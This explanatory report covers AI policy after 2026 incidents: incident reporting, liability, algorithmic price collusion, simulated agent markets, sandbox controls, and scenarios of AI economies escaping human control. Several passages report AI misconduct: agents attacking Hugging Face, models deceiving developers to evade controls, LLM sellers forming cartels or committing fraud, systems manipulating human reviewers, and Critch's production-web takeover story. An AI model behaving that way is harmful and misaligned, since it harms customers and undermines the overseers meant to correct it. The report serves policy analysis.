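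Congress might also override state laws. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding certain duties. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the June draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance. The draft's supporters answer that fifty different laws would burden American companies and help China. The Standard Oil case supports Bullock's side, since the company could not pressure every state at once. But the company also escaped Ohio by moving to New Jersey, which is a reason to set a federal minimum that states can exceed. The revised FRONTIER Act would set such a minimum, overriding only weaker state laws.

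### The July attack as a test of reporting rules

Most of the proposals include mandatory incident reporting, which requires little prediction about what AI will do next. It is therefore a good test of whether lawmakers have learned from the 2026 incidents. Several of the proposed reporting rules would not have covered the July attack.

The AI Kill Switch Act requires incidents to be reported to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the reporting requirement might not have covered it. The department's power to order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying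 an emergency order, might not have applied either.

California's definition has a different gap, because it counts a developer's loss of control of a model as a critical incident only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behavior, so lawyers could argue about whether it applied in July. In Europe, Fernández Ashman and colleagues found that the draft guidelines for high-risk systems assumed that a single system was at fault.

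Drafters can close these gaps in a sentence or two. A harder problem is that a reporting deadline starts only when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI told the public one day after it connected its agents to the attack, so no deadline in these laws would have made it report sooner. A 15-day limit would also have allowed the nine days that Anthropic took to tell the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip. New York's 72-hour limit would have been stricter if the law covered such an incident.

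Reporting duties can even slow detection. A company that must report what it finds, and may be penalized for it, has a reason not to search its old transcripts. Anthropic searched its own voluntarily in the summer. American aviation regulators address this problem by generally waiving penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days. An AI law could likewise waive penalties for prompt reports, and punish developers who fail to monitor their agents. The SAFE draft's government evaluators would already be on site, so detection would depend less on companies' willingness to look.

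Even so, prompt reporting would have been useful. OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's search, and until an incident is made public, other developers don't know what to look for.

### How far AI moves while a law takes effect

Congress has not been slow by the standards of earlier crises. If it took as long as it did after Enron's bankruptcy, it would pass a law in March 2027, 8 months after OpenAI's disclosure. But Congress may have less time to respond to this technology than it had with share markets.

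The best-known measure of its pace comes from METR, which also investigated the July attack. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, counting length as the time a skilled person would need. This doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic each put the recent doubling time at about four months. If the length doubles every d months, then over a lag of m months it grows by a factor of

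2^(m/d)

In the 18 months before most SAFE measures would begin, the length of the tasks that models can manage would grow by a factor of 2^(18/4), or about 23, if it doubles every four months, and 2^(18/7), or about 6, if it doubles every seven. If a model could manage 16-hour tasks when the bill passed, its successors could manage tasks that take about nine weeks of full-time work at the faster rate, or about two and a half weeks at the slower one.

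| Lag | Months | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for rules under the AI Kill Switch Act | 3 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Enron's bankruptcy to Sarbanes-Oxley | 8 | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| Enactment of SAFE to most of its measures | 18 | 23 times | 6 times |
| OpenAI's disclosure to the same measures, if Congress acts as fast as after Enron | 26 | 91 times | 13 times |
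| The 1929 crash to the Securities Act | 43 | About 1,700 times | 71 times |

The last rows show how poorly the old timetable suits the technology, but they are not forecasts, because either trend could break or may already have slowed with the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody can say confidently where the leading models stand now.

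Task length also doesn't measure harm. The tasks are mostly in software, and the score records only how often a model succeeds at them. Harm depends on what an agent has permission to do, how many copies are running, whether anyone is watching and how well the target is defended. An agent can delete a database in seconds, and the false murder tip took hardly any ability. But a break-in that needs ten hours of skilled work becomes feasible only when models can manage tasks that long, so damage could stay flat through several doublings of task length and then jump. Defenders also get the better models, sometimes before attackers do.

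The factor of 23 shows how outdated a rule may be on the day it takes effect. A standard written around agents that work for a day may fit badly when agents work for two months, especially if it assumes that a person reviews each finished task. The factor does not mean that accidents will be 23 times worse. The quantity that doubled in the first section's deadline calculation was the worst loss from one failure, and nobody has measured how fast that loss is growing for AI agents.

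Some of the delay gives the regulator time to hire staff and develop tests, and companies time to learn what the tests will contain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on an earlier federal blueprint, warned that a required assessment is only as strong as the capacity of the government center that carries it out. Sarbanes-Oxley had a similar delay, but accounting changed little during it.

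Congress could also lengthen the doubling time, which added far more time in the deadline calculation than a higher tolerance for loss did. The SAFE draft's limits on capability growth would do this, as would the halt to frontier development sought by the campaign group Irreplaceable. Its director told AP that a pause would give Congress enough time to write good legislation. Karl Polanyi defended the Tudor laws against enclosure on similar grounds. But a limit on American companies would not bind developers in other countries, and could do little about models people have already downloaded.

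### Liability and the firm that cannot pay

Courts can correct a failure without a new agency. Victims sue, the company pays, and other companies take more care to avoid paying too. Clayton seemed to mean something like this when he said of agents that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." That was a statement of policy, and a victim today would still have to persuade a judge under general negligence or product liability law. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

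The economist Steven Shavell analyzed the main weakness of this approach, a firm's weak incentive to prevent harm beyond its assets, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a company with assets of $100 million runs agents that have a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year would halve the chance. If H is the harm, A the company's assets and p the probability, the safeguard saves

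- society: (reduction in p) × H = 0.5% × $1 billion = $5 million a year
- the company: (reduction in p) × A = 0.5% × $100 million = $0.5 million a year

For society, the safeguard is well worth its cost, but the company would spend $2 million to save $500,000. The company would lose everything in a $100 million accident and can lose no more in a $1 billion one, so it treats the two alike. With these numbers, it would buy the safeguard only if it had at least $400 million to lose.

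The largest AI developers could have paid for the damage at Hugging Face many times over, so Shavell's problem hardly applies to them in incidents of that size. It is more serious for a small firm that runs thousands of agents on another company's model, and worst for someone with no assets who runs a downloaded model. Some disasters would cause more damage than any firm could pay for, and no court could award damages after human extinction. AP quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that AI companies are telling people that success carries a good chance "that human life ends".

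The law could push the cost back onto the firm by requiring it to hold minimum assets or buy insurance. An insurer that covered the full $1 billion in the example would charge about $10 million a year without the safeguard and $5 million with it, so the firm would have a reason to spend the $2 million. Insurance works only if the insurer can afford to pay the claim and can check that the safeguard exists. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and AI agents have produced few so far. American nuclear reactor operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a large accident, which gives each a stake in the others' safety. The law also caps their total liability, so part of Shavell's problem remains.

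Lawmakers could also make the developer pay for damage when a customer running its agents cannot. That would give developers a reason to vet customers and cut off careless ones. The rule would be harder to apply to freely downloadable models, which developers no longer control after release, and it might lead developers to stop publishing them.

In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a more unusual remedy, in which courts would add extra damages when a small accident could easily have been a disaster. Suppose the same carelessness causes fifty accidents of $1 million for every disaster of $1 billion, and the company can afford the accidents but not the disaster. If courts charged it an extra $20 million for each accident, it would, on average, have paid for the disaster before it happened. The idea suits the 2026 incidents, most of which did little damage though some could have done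 much more. But courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has not happened. American courts also rarely uphold punitive damages of ten times the actual loss or more, and in this example they would be twenty times.

In a 1984 article, Shavell argued that liability works better where firms understand their risks better than officials do, and that safety regulation works better where firms could not pay for the harm or might never face a lawsuit. He thought the two should often be used together. AI developers fit both descriptions, and the SAFE draft combines the two tools. However, liability cannot easily serve as the backstop until someone specifies how it would work. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized the blueprint it reviewed for stating liability as a single principle without explaining how to make it a workable standard.

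### Whether to wait for better evidence

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The best argument for his view is that early rules often address the wrong harm. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, contained an exemption for tests, even though it appeared two days after the public learned that an AI test had gone wrong. A larger example is the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 with particular uses of AI in mind. After ChatGPT's release, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU "scrambled" to change the act to cover generative models.

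Rules can also become hard to change. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom and supports the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He wants the government to act, but instead of detailed rules he would have private verifiers compete to check developers under government supervision. Competing verifiers might adapt faster than an agency, but developers could also choose the most lenient one unless the government disqualified those that missed serious problems.

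Roberta Romano criticized Sarbanes-Oxley because Congress adopted old ideas in an emergency with little evidence for them. The same criticism could easily apply to a law passed in the winter of 2026–27. States could supply some of the missing evidence. California's law has been in force for almost a year, and New York is about to try a faster reporting deadline. Congress could see which version produces useful reports before choosing one.

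Adam Schiff, the senator who introduced the MONITOR Act, argued for acting first in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), writing that Congress had already failed to regulate social media in time and must not repeat the mistake with AI. The comparison is imperfect because people still disagree about how much harm social media did. The July attack is stronger evidence for acting before serious harm occurs. It did little damage partly because many of the agents' runs ended early, and legislators who wait for a clearer case are relying on similar luck.

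Political attention may also fade. Stuart Banner's history of securities law suggests that opposition to regulation returns once prices recover, and AI policy has already been through one such cycle. In 2023, according to CSIS, OpenAI openly called for licenses for powerful models and governments met at a safety summit. Within a few years, the US government was opposing state attempts to regulate such models. An AP-NORC poll in September 2026 found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", but public concern can subside before legislators pass a bill.

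Uncertainty about the harm is a good reason to delay writing detailed safety standards, but a much weaker reason to delay incident reporting, keeping agents' records or creating a power to stop a dangerous model, because these are useful whichever harm comes first. An official could use a stop order to punish a company for political reasons, or be too afraid of the economic damage to issue one. The Senate negotiators' plan to let companies challenge such decisions in federal court would reduce the risk of political misuse.

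The SAFE draft partly follows this order, since emergency powers would take effect almost immediately and most other duties later. Any incident reporting subject to the 18-month delay would be easy to start sooner, because the largest developers already have to report some incidents to California.

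## Markets run by algorithms: fuel pricing and simulated agent markets

The agents that attacked Hugging Face left a victim that could complain and records that investigators could read. Software can also harm customers without any such incident. If competing sellers' programs learn to keep prices a few cents too high, each customer loses a little and has little reason to call a regulator. The best evidence that this has happened comes from German gas stations, and researchers needed three years to produce it.

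### What pricing software did to German fuel prices

Pricing software that learns from experience became widely available to German gas stations in 2017. It uses a station's costs, its sales, and its competitors' prices to set new prices throughout the day, and it favors strategies that have earned more in the past. Clark and Ershov (2023) report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that vendors say most customers let it run without human intervention.

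No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in a longer study also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred it from the stations' behavior. Using price changes from every station in the country from 2016 to 2018, they measured how often each station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a competitor. They then found the week in which each measure shifted most sharply. If at least two of the three shifts came within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 30 percent of stations qualified, and most of these adopted in mid-2017, just as the software came on the market.

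Stations that adopted the software differed from those that didn't, which could distort a simple comparison. For example, a station with a tough new competitor might buy the software and cut its prices at the same time. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a particular station would. They chose this measure because a brand's head office may subsidize new technology at all its stations for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one of them.

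The study measured the software's effect on margins, defined as the pump price minus the wholesale price and taxes. In two-station markets without the software, the margin averaged about 8.4 cents per liter.

| Local market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | None detectable |
| Two stations, one adopts | None detectable |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 3.2 cents, or about 38 percent |

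The software apparently raised margins by weakening competition. If it had only predicted demand or wholesale prices better, it should have helped stations without competitors too, but those stations' average margins did not change, and their highest prices fell by about a cent.

Margins rose slowly after both stations adopted the programs. They were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months, which was not statistically significant, and 1.2 cents higher in the next six, though the evidence was still weak. After a year they were 3.9 cents higher. Programs that simply failed to compete would have raised margins at once, so Assad and colleagues concluded that these programs had learned not to compete.

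The 38 percent figure is uncertain. Both stations adopted pricing algorithms in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station postal codes, and the margin of error for the increase runs from about 1 to 5.5 cents. A later version of the study changed the test for adoption and counted only about 20 percent of stations as adopters. According to Clark and Ershov, it still found that margins rose by almost 40 percent in areas with two or three stations where all of them adopted.

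### How programs can keep prices high without an agreement

Suppose two stations face each other across a road (the numbers are invented). Each sells 1,000 liters an hour at a margin of 10 cents and earns €100. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and the other doesn't respond, the first sells 1,600 liters at a margin of 8 cents and earns €128. Once the other matches the cut, both sell 1,000 liters at 8 cents and earn €80. The station that cut its price gains €28 an hour until its competitor responds, then loses €20 an hour until prices recover. The cut pays only if

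€28 × (hours until the competitor responds) > €20 × (hours from then until prices recover)

A manager who checks prices by hand might take ten hours to respond, so the cut is profitable unless prices then stay low for more than 14 hours. If a program responds in five minutes, the gain is only about €2.30, and seven minutes of lower prices cancel it. A program that experiments with price cuts will lose money on them and so make fewer. Two such programs can settle at a high price without exchanging a message, and their owners may not know.

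Emilio Calvano and colleagues produced this result in simulations published in 2020. Their programs learned to charge high prices and to punish a price cut, but only for a limited time. They needed more than 500,000 rounds to learn this, which would take at least a year if each round lasted a few minutes.

The German stations behaved much as the example predicts. In two-station markets where both had adopted the software, a station became 18 percentage points more likely to match a price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to follow an increase. The usually more expensive station undercut the other on about 10 percent of days in markets without the software, and almost never where both stations used it.

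Software can also raise prices without learning to punish competitors. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show in a model that when one firm can respond faster than its competitor, both may charge more, because the slower firm knows a price cut will win it few customers. The German markets with one adopter do not fit this model, but Assad and colleagues thought it suited other markets, such as cold medicine.

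A rule meant to help drivers find the cheapest fuel may have made the problem in Germany worse. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change immediately to a public database, which also lets pricing software track every competitor's prices and learn from the results. But the researchers could not have detected the increase without this database, and few other markets publish every price.

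### What competition law can reach

Competition law forbids agreements between competitors, and authorities usually look for evidence that the competitors communicated. A station that buys software on its own and lets it run has not made an agreement with anyone, so in most countries it has not broken the law. Assad and colleagues said they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any fuel brand or software company.

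Clark and Ershov suggest that officials test pricing programs in simulated markets before sellers use them. Unlike a manager's pricing rule, a program's is in its code, so officials could look for programs that respond to price cuts in order to keep prices high. This is difficult because honest competitors also match lower prices. A program that learns could also pass the test and start to keep prices high later. The German programs apparently took a year to do so.

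American authorities have gone further, mainly against competitors that use the same software. RealPage makes software that recommends rents to landlords. When asked what part the software had played in a 14.5 percent rise in Nashville's rents, one of the company's executives answered, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly" (Sethi, 2026, *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*). The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that it used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors.

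RealPage settled in November 2025, accepting a court-appointed monitor and agreeing not to market software that uses sensitive data less than a year old or from current leases. Three days earlier, 26 other firms had settled a related class action for $141.8 million, according to Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*. None of the firms admitted liability. In 2026 the Justice Department proposed similar limits for Willow Bridge, a large apartment manager. Under the proposal, the software Willow Bridge uses for one property could not use nonpublic data even from another of its own properties, according to Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*. California, New York and Connecticut passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025, and New Jersey passed two in 2026.

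Federal appeals courts have reached opposite results in lawsuits over the same hotel pricing software. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a Las Vegas case, while on July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit let a case over Atlantic City's casino hotels proceed. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels To Proceed* explains that only the Atlantic City plaintiffs alleged that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. According to lawyers at Baker McKenzie, those plaintiffs also say the hotels followed the software's recommendations about 90 percent of the time, but the court has not yet decided whether any of these allegations are true.

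In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, three California drivers accuse about a dozen companies, including Walmart and 7-Eleven, of fixing gasoline prices through software from Kalibrate. They say the software encourages stations to upload private price data. Kalibrate denies their claims. In *Gas giants use AI to raise prices, lawsuit says*, McGlinchy (2026) describes the case as a test of California's amended antitrust law, under which competitors who use a common pricing program may be fixing prices even if they never communicate directly.

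These laws and settlements mostly address shared software and confidential data. They would do little about two stations using separate programs that learned only from public prices. Nobody knows whether the German stations shared a program. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) describes an intermediate case, where firms buy separate programs that make similar predictions because their developers used similar data or started from the same AI model. Many AI agents would fit this description, since a few companies make the most capable models.

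The Cato Institute (2026) defends pricing software because it finds accurate prices faster, which directs goods to the people who value them most. German stations without local competitors had lower top prices, which supports this view. But better information alone doesn't explain why margins rose only where every competitor had the software.

| Test | Pricing software at German gas stations |
|---|---|
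| Bounded | Yes. A few cents per liter |
| Reversible | For the market, yes. Drivers are unlikely to get their money back |
| Visible | Poorly. The first evidence came three years after the software |
| Corrected before a worse one | Partly. New American rules cover shared software, but not separate programs that learn from public prices |
| Leaves the corrector intact | Yes |

Assad and colleagues first circulated their study of algorithmic fuel pricing in July 2020 and published it in a journal in 2024. Where both stations in a two-station market adopted pricing algorithms, pump prices rose by about 4 cents per liter, or €2 for a 50-liter tank. Stuart Banner found that new securities laws usually follow crashes, and an overcharge of €2 does not cause one. If the same overcharge occurred in thousands of markets, it would cost the public a great deal, but legislators would still have no obvious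 moment to act.

### Price wars and fake sellers in Agent Bazaar

Pricing software only sets prices, but agents built on language models could run whole businesses. Researchers have begun to test these agents in simulated markets, where a failure costs nobody any money.

Some of these agents also learned to keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported that sellers built on GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of the sellers' instructions changed prices a lot. In Vending-Bench Arena, a 2025 test by Andon Labs in which agents run competing vending businesses, leading models formed what amounted to price cartels.

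Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, found the opposite problem. In their first simulation, "The Crash", five firms sell an identical product for 365 days. Each firm pays $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads. Every day, the firms' agents set prices and decide how much stock to buy. About 30 customers then arrive, and each looks at a few firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of cash leaves the market permanently.

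The researchers ran the simulation three times with each of three models. When customers compared three firms, the results were as follows.

| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The Gemini firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost and most of them failed. With no competitors left, the survivor raised its price to more than three times its cost. The Claude firms stayed in business at a modest profit without any special instructions.

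Karten and colleagues then introduced "stabilizing firms", which ran on the same models but had instructions never to sell below cost and not to follow competitors' price cuts. These firms also reviewed their own best days before each decision. When each customer saw only one firm, having three stabilizing firms out of five kept bankruptcies between 13 and 20 percent for all three models. When customers compared three firms, more than 80 percent of the Gemini and GPT firms still failed with three stabilizing firms, and the GPT rate was higher than with none. With five stabilizing firms, the Gemini rate fell to 7 percent. When customers compared all five firms, at least 65 percent failed for every model, even if all five were stabilizing.

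That last result probably comes more from the simulation's design than from reckless agents. If every customer sees every price and the products are identical, the cheapest firm makes all the sales, and a firm that charges a cent more sells nothing but must still pay its overheads. Real shops keep some customers despite higher prices because they are closer or more pleasant. According to the paper's profit formula, firms also pay a daily tax of 5 percent of their cash, which would halve idle savings in about two weeks and leave them little protection against a bad month.

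The second simulation, "The Lemon Market", concerns fraud. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest agent controls three, six or nine of the sellers, describes poor cars as good ones, and replaces any false seller whose reputation falls too far. Fraud accounted for less than 5 percent of revenue with three false sellers and 10 to 17 percent with nine. The buyers were fairly good at avoiding fraud, given that nine false sellers made up three quarters of the market. But they also bought less, and the number of bids per round fell from about ten to six. When the researchers told buyers to check prices and reputations against the descriptions, the false sellers' share of revenue fell by roughly 30 percent in a test with six of them.

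Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, in both markets. In The Crash, competitors without stabilizing instructions had all failed before the training, but 68 percent survived alongside the trained firms. The researchers compared 20 models with a score they call economic alignment:

score = ¼ × [(1 − bankruptcy rate) × (1 − price volatility) + fraud detection rate × (1 − rate of deceptive purchases) + market survival rate + profit]

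Each part is scaled so that the score runs from 0 to 1. The trained model came first with 0.79, against 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT 5.4. The researchers had trained it in these same markets to do many of the things the score measures, which makes its lead less impressive. Larger models did not reliably do better, so firms cannot assume that a more capable agent will be a safer trader.

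The score also has a flaw that matters for the German case. It rewards firms for surviving, keeping prices steady and making money, but doesn't directly count what customers in The Crash pay, so a cartel could score very well. The stabilizing firms' instructions resemble a cartel's, and real competitors who agreed on them would risk prosecution. A designer trying to prevent price wars also has to make sure the remedy does not fix prices.

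### How much a simulation can show

Simulations are good for showing that a failure is possible and for comparing rules with everything else held constant. Researchers can let a simulated market collapse, change one instruction and run it again the same afternoon, which allows Wildavsky's trial and error without harming anyone. The German researchers had to wait for stations to adopt the software and could not repeat the experiment.

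A simulation cannot show how often agents will fail in a real economy. Prices at three times cost would normally attract new sellers, but nobody can enter The Crash after it starts. Owners also cannot dismiss an agent that loses money every day. Each setting was run only three times, and Karten and colleagues acknowledge that they left out differences between products and sudden shifts in demand that affect many buyers at once. They expect the failures to be worse in real markets. They may be right, but new competitors and watchful owners could also make the failures milder.

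The experimental results conflict on whether agents tend toward price wars or cartels, so designers should prepare for both. Other failures may appear in other settings. In Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents shopping for services on behalf of customers strongly favored the first offer they received, which gave a fast seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better one.

### Building protection in beforehand

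If agents can fail in ways that regulators would take years to notice, it makes sense to limit the damage in advance. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes partitioned agent markets called sandboxes, which could be stricter in some industries than in others. Agents for high-risk industries might have to perform well in a sealed market first, while low-risk ones could trade in the open from the start. The paper also suggests a separate currency, which would need rules for exchanging it into ordinary money so that a crash doesn't spread outside the sandbox.

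In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed plan. They worry that many agents with limited abilities could together become as capable as a person at any task, without anyone noticing. They propose four layers of defense: the market's own rules, safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. The table describes some of the market's rules. Tomašev and colleagues themselves raise the weaknesses of insulation and bonds.

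| Mechanism | How it would work | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insulation | Agents reach the outside world only through monitored channels, and people approve important actions | Every useful channel is also a way out |
| Circuit breakers | Sudden volatility or a burst of transactions triggers higher fees or speed limits, then a full pause | High but steady prices trigger nothing |
| Verified identity | Each agent, including any that another agent creates, has an unforgeable ID tied to a legal owner | Somebody trustworthy has to run the register |
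| Bonds | An agent deposits money before risky work and loses it for misconduct | The AI system that judges misconduct can itself be deceived |
| Collusion detection | Software searches trading records for price fixing and circular trades | Sellers that learn from public prices may leave no suspicious trades |

Circuit breakers suit the price war in The Crash, as trading halts suited the Flash Crash, but the German price increases would not have triggered them. Identity and trading records would have helped in the German case, because researchers could have seen which stations used the software and when. Monitoring would also be more useful if overseers compared prices with costs, since a steady price can still be too high.

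Insulation is harder to get right, because an agent market that cannot affect the outside world is of little use.

Tomašev and colleagues call this conflict between insulation and usefulness the leakage problem. Human approval helps only while there are few actions to approve. If agents requested a million approvals a day and each took 30 seconds (both invented figures), reviewing them would take more than 1,000 people working full time. Tomašev and colleagues add that a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. They recommend starting with narrow, controllable uses to learn which channels are safe.

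Several layers are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers missed one dangerous event in ten, independently of the others, all four would miss one in 10,000. But if the monitors and judges ran on the same model as the agents, a trick that fooled one might fool them all, and the four layers could be little better than one.

### Who could impose these rules

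A marketplace owner could require identities and bonds from every agent that trades there. But the owner would have trouble keeping those agents, because safety checks take time and money, and agents that skip them could offer lower prices elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues recognize this danger and suggest safety certificates that would let certified agents charge more. Customers might pay extra for protection from fraud, but sellers profit from high prices, so they have no reason to buy a certificate that prevents high prices.

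A government has more power because it could forbid banks and payment networks to handle payments for unregistered agents, which would affect any agent that needs ordinary money. Agents paid in cryptocurrency or based abroad would be harder to reach, so the plan also calls for international coordination. Whoever ran the register could exclude competitors from the market, much as the railroads' rebates once helped Standard Oil do. That is a reason not to let any company that sells agents run it, including Google, whose researchers wrote both proposals.

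The rules would be easiest to impose before many businesses depend on agents. The main federal bills of December 2026 focus on the most capable models, but the German stations raised their prices with less advanced algorithms.

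## Whether AI economies would weaken the institutions that correct them

In most of the cases so far, the institution that corrected the market survived. Congress outlasted the crash of 1929, and the federal government was strong enough to break up Standard Oil. An economy of AI agents could end differently if people came to depend on it so heavily that no legislature or court could change it. No such economy exists, so the evidence consists of two scenarios, small-scale examples of some of the steps in those scenarios, and the history of earlier technologies.

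### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described one of the scenarios in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In it, several companies sell software that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff, and firms that keep slower human managers lose business. The most automated firms prefer to trade with each other because they can close deals without waiting for people. Eventually, automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing supply each other with everything they need, forming what Critch calls a production web.

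At first the public benefits because goods become very cheap. Regulators struggle to follow what the firms are doing, especially once the firms stop using banks and pay each other in digital currencies. By the time people agree that the firms' goals threaten human survival, they rely on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them. The firms keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

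| Step | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Firms let software make business decisions | Observed for narrow tasks, such as setting fuel prices |
| Competition forces other firms to follow | Observed in share trading, conjectured for whole companies |
| Automated firms trade mainly with each other | Conjectured. Trading programs did so for seconds in the Flash Crash |
| Regulators lose track of the firms | Partly observed. The overcharge at German gas stations took three years to find |
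| Low prices hide the harm | Partly observed. Kerosene became cheaper as Standard Oil gained its monopoly |
| People cannot stop the firms without losing necessities | Conjectured |
| The firms destroy what people need to live | Conjectured |

Critch retold the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. But countries with looser rules attract the automated firms and grow quickly, so other countries relax their rules too. Each version ends the same way because competition keeps pushing toward more automation, whoever takes each step.

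Critch calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and she catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. Similarly, a regulator that shut down one firm in a production web would not stop the web, because another firm would take over its business.

He also wrote a much faster version, in which organizations run entirely by software start building well-defended facilities within six months of the first such organization's launch. By comparison, Congress took eight months to respond to Enron. This version is the least convincing, because mines and factories usually take years to plan and build, even for owners with plenty of money.

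The scenario also requires officials to be unable or unwilling to enforce laws outside antitrust, such as environmental law. Critch writes that nobody could prove harm in court, because the test under American antitrust law is whether consumers are worse off, and the firms' goods are cheap. But a company that poisons drinking water breaks environmental law no matter what it charges.

### Would the agents warn their owners?

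Other AI safety researchers objected that the agents in Critch's story must already be misaligned, pursuing goals other than their owners'. They argued that shareholders want to stay alive as well as earn income, so a software chief executive that served them well would tell the board where events were heading. Similar advisers would warn the American and Chinese governments, which regulate companies over far less than human extinction. A few powerful governments could also reach an agreement more easily than thousands of firms.

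The critics added that a firm could look after people and still compete. Suppose its competitors reinvest 99 percent of their income, while it reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on its owners. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, then by the time the competitors have grown 10,000-fold, the firm will have grown

10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900-fold

It falls behind by less than a third over an enormous expansion.

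Critch replied that the main drawback is lost time. At first the board reviews the software's decisions, but the reviews slow the company down, so the directors tell the software to act without asking. The software warns them that they will like some of its decisions less, but they go ahead because their competitors have done the same. Every board would prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to do it alone.

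The objection is strong against the ending of Critch's story. Software that keeps its owners content while leading them to their deaths has failed at its basic job, and developers have every reason to prevent that. The objection is weaker against the earlier loss of control, because people don't always act on warnings. Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 emails about an error, and OpenAI's staff decided not to stop a test after an alert in June 2026. Even an owner who believes a warning may gain little by slowing down alone, just as the pigeon netter gained almost nothing by sparing a bird that somebody else would kill. A government could make all the firms slow down together, if it were still willing and able to.

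### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why governments might not keep serving people in an AI economy. Economies and states serve people partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers, whose wages then pay for what companies sell, and about 60 percent of American output has gone to labor for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

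If AI did most work better and more cheaply, wages would fall and governments would collect more of their revenue from AI companies. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government raises $80 billion from ordinary people and $20 billion from other sources. Later, it raises $60 billion from ordinary people and $300 billion from AI companies. A tax strike by ordinary people would then cost the government about 17 percent of its revenue instead of 80 percent, so it could ignore the strikers more easily, even if it spent more on them than before.

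The nearest precedent is the rentier state, a country whose government gets its income from sources such as oil instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues note that such governments depend less on their people and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, they write that autocratic governments needed educated workers, and that schooling helped bring about democracy within two generations.

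The evidence from oil states is mixed. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and remained one afterward. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to produce dictatorship. Established democracies may therefore keep their institutions even if AI companies pay most of the taxes. But even the richest oil states still needed people to staff their police and armies, and those people could refuse orders. If AI systems replaced them, governments would lose that restraint.

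| Step | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI takes over tasks from people | Observed, most clearly in programming |
| Most people can no longer earn a living by working | Conjectured. After earlier inventions, people moved to other work |
| Governments live mainly on taxes from AI companies | Conjectured, with oil states as a disputed precedent |
| AI replaces most police, soldiers and officials | Conjectured |
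| Companies use their wealth to weaken regulation | Observed long before AI, for example in the tobacco industry |
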